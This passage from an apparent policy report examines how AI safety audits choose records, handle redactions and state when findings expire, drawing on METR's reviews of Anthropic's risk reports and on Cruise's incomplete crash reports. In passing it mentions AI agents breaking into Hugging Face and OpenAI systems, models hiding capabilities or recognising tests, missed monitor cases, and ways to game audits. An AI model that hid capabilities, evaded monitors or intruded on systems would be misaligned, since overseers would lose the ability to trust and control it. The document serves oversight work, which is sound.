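METR was much less satisfied with the evidence that the models were aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that severe misalignment of a general and unknown kind was "very unlikely", but it concedes in its section on limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company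 believes. METR and Anthropic therefore accept similar uncertainties but disagree about how much confidence the evidence justifies.

METR is the only public source for Anthropic's response to the review. The company gave feedback before publication, and METR made minor changes to wording and method. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic redacted nothing. By then Anthropic had also announced a new policy that gives independent evaluators more access to information, and METR expected future reviews to follow different terms.

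One such review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared two weeks later. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This review covered a different section and question from the earlier one, so greater access may not explain the sharper disagreement.

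| Engagement | What the reviewers saw | The company's power over the text | What they could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, August | Transcripts, messages and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Whether important information was missing |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could redact anything or veto publication | There were none |
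| Automated research, November | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it. Readers of the October review know that Anthropic allowed it to be published intact, but they might not hear about a review that a company had blocked. If several reviewers work under a veto and only the favourable reviews are published, the published set will be too favourable even if each review is honest.

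### Cruise's crash reports

Regulators have punished Cruise, a self-driving car subsidiary of General Motors, for giving an account of a crash that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

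Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant the video to show what had happened and had not mentioned the dragging. It also found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's motor vehicle department said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The company's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

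Those reports could give the wrong impression of the car even if everything in them was accurate. A human driver had caused the first collision, and the Cruise car had little time to avoid the second. But the reports omitted the pullover, which was the best evidence of how safe the car's software was because the software itself had initiated it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The following year, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permits almost certainly cost the company far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

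Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement and did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. A sceptic might discount that finding because Cruise was paying the firm. The penalties did not depend on the finding, because a federal order required crash reports and Cruise's were incomplete. In contrast, California saw no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face breach.

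The crash suggests that an auditor should ask for records that continue until the vehicle or AI agent has stopped acting for good. The part Cruise omitted began a few seconds after what looked like a natural end point for the recording. OpenAI's end date of 13 July was reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but it left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems over the next six days.

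### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to withhold some records. A full account of how agents broke into a system could help other attackers, and a list of the cases a monitor missed would show them what to imitate. The Frontier Model Forum argues that documents supplied to reviewers must balance completeness against security, particularly where details of a safeguard would help someone defeat it. It also points out that repeating a company's tests exactly may be impossible without revealing trade secrets.

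Other people have interests in the records too. Transcripts can contain users' private conversations or the names of organisations that have not yet fixed a weakness. Wijk and colleagues left out some of OpenAI's search terms because those terms named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the breach.

Legal exposure is a harder case because a frank internal account can become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that expects this may write less down or stop inviting outsiders, which would leave auditors with less information than they have now. But an injured person's lawyer may want the same facts as the auditor, and the company's wish to avoid paying damages is not a good reason to hide them.

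These reasons mostly justify withholding details, and rarely justify hiding that an event took place, when it happened or that a record of it exists. Cruise, for example, had no trade secret to protect when it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Secrecy also harms the field as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the science is not yet mature enough to support talk of auditing and verifying, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. If so, the public can learn from a confidential review what one group of experts believes, but other experts can't check the evidence for mistakes.

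### Sampling by the auditor

The most direct remedy for a selected set of transcripts is to let the auditor choose them:

1. The company exports a list of every run in the period from the system that schedules or bills them, with the date, model and type of task.
2. It gives the auditor a hash of the list, so that neither side can change it unnoticed.
3. The auditor picks runs at random, and the company supplies those transcripts in full.
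4. The auditor counts any the company cannot produce and asks why.

If an auditor finds no misbehaviour of a certain kind in 300 random transcripts, its rate is probably below 1 in 100. The auditor can't infer such a limit from 300 transcripts that the company picked.

Random sampling will not find very rare events. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An auditor sampling at random would have to read more than a hundred million transcripts to have a good chance of finding even one of the four.

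For events this rare, the auditor can use a sample to test the company's search. Some of the sample should come from the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage passed over, to see whether any of them show internet access. The auditor can also plant known cases. Anthropic's search found all four of its known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only about half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

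### An index of withheld items

A company can list what it has withheld without revealing the contents. Similarly, a party in an American court that refuses to hand over documents on grounds of legal privilege has to describe each one well enough for the other side to challenge the refusal.

For an AI audit, each entry could give the record's date and type, the system involved, and who decided to withhold the record and why. It should also give the safety claim that the record bears on and whether the record supports that claim. Companies will probably resist disclosing whether the record supports the claim, which is the most useful item. If Anthropic had stated in its public report that it was withholding, say, seven of ten examples of behaviour its monitors had missed, readers would have known to trust the monitoring less, and an attacker would have learned almost nothing.

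The index has to cover the whole period and every system in the claim, or the company can still select records by choosing what the index covers. The auditor can check the index against the list of runs used for sampling.

### Sealed review

In a sealed review, someone outside the company reads the withheld material and reports whether the public version gives a fair picture. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report in February 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) included a synopsis of the redactions. The October review of the misalignment section is the best evidence that sealed review is worth doing, because the withheld examples changed the reviewers' minds on at least one point.

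Cotra objects that readers have to trust the reviewer's account. A company could reduce this problem by letting a second reviewer, chosen by someone else, read the same material. Reviewers can also show how their views changed. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers can see whether METR dropped a criticism between versions and judge whether the explanation is good enough.

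Sealed review covers only the material that the reviewer receives. The Frontier Model Forum lists selective use of supportive data among the flaws that reviewers look for, but a reviewer cannot notice that a company ignored a contrary result if neither version includes it.

### A published statement of scope

The easiest remedy for selective records is a short statement about redactions at the front of the audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. It then states that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions.

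A fuller statement would cover:

- the dates in scope, who set them, and the dates the evidence actually covers
- the systems included, and any more capable internal system left out
- who selected the records, and the search they used
- the questions that the company excluded or added
- who could redact the report or stop its publication, and whether they did
- any fees, credits or other benefits the auditor received

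None of this reveals a security weakness or a user's data. The auditor should get the company's written agreement to publish it before the work begins, because a company that already knows the findings has more reason to object. If the company refuses then, the auditor can still decline the engagement.

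## Stating what the audit supports and when it expires

Once readers know which records the auditor saw, they need to know what the auditor concluded and how long they can rely on that conclusion. A finding such as "the model is safe" leaves out both what exactly it covers and how long it holds. Someone who quotes it a year later cannot tell which version the auditor tested or whether the provider has since replaced the safety filter.

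### The parts of a finding

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and explain any exclusions, including those caused by refused access. They also want each certification to specify the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it is based on, and the criteria for deciding which changes would require a new evaluation.

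Their sample conclusion for a short audit, about help with novel cyberattacks, leaves much of this out. It begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". This gives the length of the test and the type of access, but not which snapshot the auditor tested, in which weeks, or when the conclusion stops applying. The sample is only an illustration, but if an auditor copied it, readers could not tell what dates the finding covered.

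| Part | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Safety | The share of harmful requests refused, from a described pool |
| System | The provider's model | Snapshot, access route, filter, system prompt and settings |
| Dates | 2026 | Each day of testing, and any long gap between them |
| Records seen | Company documents | The deployment log for the whole evaluation window |
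| Records refused | No mention | The full incident list, with the date of the request and the company's reason |
| Expiry | No mention | A final date, and the changes that would end the finding sooner |

An expiry event is useful only if somebody will notice it. If a finding lapses when the filter changes, the report should also name who will watch for that change and where they will announce it.

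### A worked example

Suppose that on day 0 an auditor draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from a large private pool and sends them to a model, which refuses 98.0 per cent. On day 60 the auditor draws a fresh 1,000 from the same pool, and the model refuses 96.4 per cent. Runs on the same day differ by about half a percentage point. The provider's log records a change to the safety filter on day 40.

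To judge whether the fall of 1.6 points could be due to chance, the auditor calculates its standard error:

√(0.972 × 0.028 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.0074

Here 0.972 is the refusal rate in the two samples combined. Dividing 1.6 points by 0.74 points gives z ≈ 2.2. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from 0.2 to 3.0 points, so the evidence that the rate fell is fairly good, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain. The model answered 36 harmful requests per thousand, up from 20, an increase of 80 per cent. The true increase could be as small as 5 per cent, or the number could have tripled.

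The half-point difference between same-day runs doesn't weaken this result. Two samples of 1,000 would typically differ by about that much by chance, and the standard error already allows for it. But same-day runs can't show how much the model varies from one day to the next. If daily variation added another standard error of half a point, z would drop to about 1.8 and the fall would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level.

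The new filter is the obvious suspect, but a change missing from the log could also be responsible. The provider could test this by running the day 60 requests with the old filter. Suppose it refuses. The evidence then allows this finding:

> On day 60, snapshot X-1 refused 96.4 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests (95 per cent interval 95.1 to 97.4). The auditor used the provider's API with the default filter and no system prompt. On day 0, the same snapshot refused 98.0 per cent of another 1,000 requests from the same pool. The fall is probably real, although the auditor did not measure day-to-day variation. The provider's deployment log for days 0 to 60 shows a new filter on day 40 and no other change. The provider would not run a test with the old filter, so the auditor cannot say what caused the fall. This finding expires on day 150, or earlier if the provider changes the snapshot, filter,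 system prompt or routing.

The final date is a judgement, but the auditor can base it on how often the provider changes the system. If changes occur independently and every 60 days on average, the probability of no change in t days is e^(−t/60). This is 61 per cent for 30 days, 22 per cent for 90 days and about 0.2 per cent for a year. One change in 60 days is too little evidence to estimate the average well, so the auditor should ask for a log covering a longer period.

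### The same finding with a missing log entry

Now suppose that the provider changed the filter on day 40 but never logged it. The test results are the same, so the opening sentences can stay. The part about the log and the expiry has to change:

> The provider's log shows no change between day 0 and day 60. Either the log is incomplete, or refusals vary from day to day by more than the auditor measured. The results therefore describe the system only on day 0 and day 60. The auditor will repeat a shorter test every week. This finding expires on day 90, or earlier if a weekly result falls below the minimum in the test plan.

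If the log were complete, the auditor could reasonably apply the day 60 result to the whole period since day 40, because nothing else had changed, but the missing entry leaves no basis for doing so. An expiry clause that depended on the log would also be unreliable, since a provider that failed to record one filter change might fail to record the next. The second version therefore depends on repeated tests and has an earlier final date.

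### The same finding with a selected incident file

Suppose instead that the log is complete, and the company also supplies 12 incident records chosen by its own staff. Three of them, all from after day 40, describe harmful requests that the system answered. It would be tempting to cite these as confirmation that the new filter made things worse, but the staff may simply have picked recent cases. The auditor can add only this:

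> The provider's staff chose 12 incident records for this audit. Three show that the system gave users harmful answers after day 40. The auditor cannot tell from these records how often this happened or whether it became more common. On day 50 the auditor asked for the full incident list, and the provider refused, citing users' privacy.

The model answered 36 of the auditor's 1,000 requests, so if many users make similar requests, some of them have probably received harmful answers too. If none of the 12 records had described a harmful answer, that would have suggested that the company had missed such cases or left them out.

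Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two financial auditing standards as precedents. Those standards generally lead to a qualified opinion or no opinion when an auditor cannot get enough evidence, which is milder than assuming that the missing records are damaging. The milder response seems right here because privacy can be a genuine reason to withhold records. A harsher response would be reasonable if the company also refused to supply the list with users' details removed.

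### Repeating the audit at fixed intervals

The simplest rule is to repeat every audit after a set time. New York City's hiring-tool law lets employers rely on a bias audit for one year from the date it took place, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

Employers can easily plan for a yearly audit, and job applicants can easily check its date, but the guidance doesn't mention a new audit when the tool changes. The hiring data behind the audit can also be more than a year old, because the year is counted from the audit. The law sets no specific limit on the data's age, though employers must publish its source and an explanation of it. The law also doesn't require employers to take any particular action on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

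In the invented example, a yearly rule would let people rely on the 98.0 per cent figure for almost 11 months after the new filter arrived.

### Repeating it when the system changes

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with a different duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
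| Drift | A measurable shift in answers across a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, routing, tools or the computation allowed per answer | Log the change within a fixed period |

The new filter on day 40 would set off the component trigger, so the provider would have to log it. The fall in refusals would require a full re-evaluation if the threshold were one point, but not if it were two. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open how to set them.

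Their scheme also needs regular testing. Only the safety test can show that refusals have shifted, so a provider that logged every filter change but never tested afterwards might never set off the capability trigger. The obvious solution is to require a short test after each component change, and a full audit only if that test gives a bad result.

### Continuous access and the four AI Assurance Levels

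The third approach is to give auditors continuing access so that they can see changes as they happen. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit warrants. Continuing access becomes extensive at the third level.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled prompting, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
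| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence, and favourable results that the company cherry-picked | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
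| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions soon go out of date. At AAL-2 the auditor also checks that the audited model is the one the company deploys. At AAL-3 a certification lapses automatically when something material changes. AAL-4 is for cases where even a determined cheat must not succeed, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

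In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Auditors therefore cannot yet count on the access that would make continuous auditing most reliable.

The three approaches can also be combined. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring API behaviour automatically and continuously. For a finding about refusals, the yearly review would then mainly serve to catch changes the other two had missed.

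### Cost, gaming and trivial changes

At the estimated prices, four AAL-1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, close to the cost of continuous access. Event-based auditing therefore saves money only if most changes don't trigger a full audit.

Suppose a provider changes some component 50 times a year and runs a short test after each change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even if refusals never change, the tests will raise two or three false alarms a year. If each one led to an AAL-1 audit, those audits would cost roughly $0.75 million to $1.5 million a year. With a stricter level of 1 in 1,000, a false alarm would come about once in 20 years, but the fall in the invented example would not be significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, the auditor would need about 3,600 requests in each run instead of 1,000.

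Providers cannot reliably tell which changes are trivial, as Anthropic found with its 25-word limit in Claude Code. A short test after every change therefore seems a better compromise than a list of exemptions, even though exempting changes that look trivial would take less work.

Providers can also game the rules. They can delay a risky change until after the next audit if they know its date, or train a model to pass a test they have seen while its behaviour gets worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but don't expect either to solve the problem completely. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's prompts. They also suggest adding marked data to the test so the auditor can later check whether a model has trained on it.

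Fresh prompts make gaming harder, but they also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose the auditor in the example had used the same 1,000 requests on both days, and the model had begun to answer 20 that it used to refuse and to refuse 4 that it used to answer. The refusal rate would still fall by 1.6 points, but z would be 16/√24, or about 3.3. An auditor could sensibly use a mix of secret repeated requests and fresh ones. If the model did much better on the repeated requests, the auditor would have reason to suspect that it had been trained on them.

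Continuous access makes it harder for a company to prepare for a test, but an auditor who works with the same company for years may become reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits.

### Auditing a class of models

Facchini proposes auditing a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence does not expire every time the provider replaces one. Facchini argues that some biases belong to a whole class of models, probably because developers train them on similar data. In Facchini's study, a preference for founders from elite universities appeared in all ten models on the original pitch, but its size varied widely.

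| Claim | Could a class-wide audit support it? |
|---|---|
| Models of this kind tend to favour founders from elite universities | Yes, if the report lists the exceptions |
| The preference is worth about 17,000 euros | No, because the amount differs between models and over time |
| Models of this kind tend to share a particular weakness in their safeguards | Possibly, if the auditor tests models from several developers |
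| The system refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests | No, because the rate depends on the version and the filter |
| The model cannot help with a novel cyberattack | No, because its successor may be more capable |

A class-wide audit is therefore better evidence of a shared flaw than of the next model's safety. Even so, if Facchini's ten models were a random sample of independent models, up to about a quarter of similar models could still lack the preference. The actual uncertainty is greater because several of the ten were successors of others.

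The auditor also has to measure a property in more than one way, because a successor model can show the same bias in a different form, as DeepSeek's did.

Facchini's second proposal is to include a version record in every response, with the name of the model the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the configuration. If this record also covered the filter, the auditor in the invented example could find the change on day 40 even if nobody had logged it. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider to report the record accurately, but a change that appeared in every response would be much harder to forget than one that somebody had to enter in a log.

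Facchini also wants a deprecation notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint to trigger a new audit. This would help organisations that use someone else's model, since they have no control over when it changes. Under New York City's law, the employer is responsible for ensuring an audit takes place, even if a vendor built the tool.

### How far current law ties re-evaluation to change

American state laws on frontier AI cover changes to a model, but they largely let the developer decide which changes count. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Each large developer also describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial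 enough to require a report, and it must review that framework at least once a year.

Illinois requires yearly independent audits, which California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These audits mainly check whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to cover the developer's compliance and internal controls, the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. It does not require the report to list the snapshots the auditor examined or give an expiry date. An auditor can and should add both, because a developer could comply fully in January and change its filters in February.

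The EU's rules have a similar gap. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules use terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training and would not cover most changes to filters or routing. A company that offers a high-risk system must monitor it throughout its lifetime, yet Facchini found no notice period in the AI Act for changes to a model that the company buys from someone else.

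None of these laws would clearly require a new safety evaluation after the filter change in the invented example. In California, it would depend on whether a new filter counts as modifying the model and, if so, on what the developer's own framework treats as substantial. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by listing filter changes among the events that end the finding.
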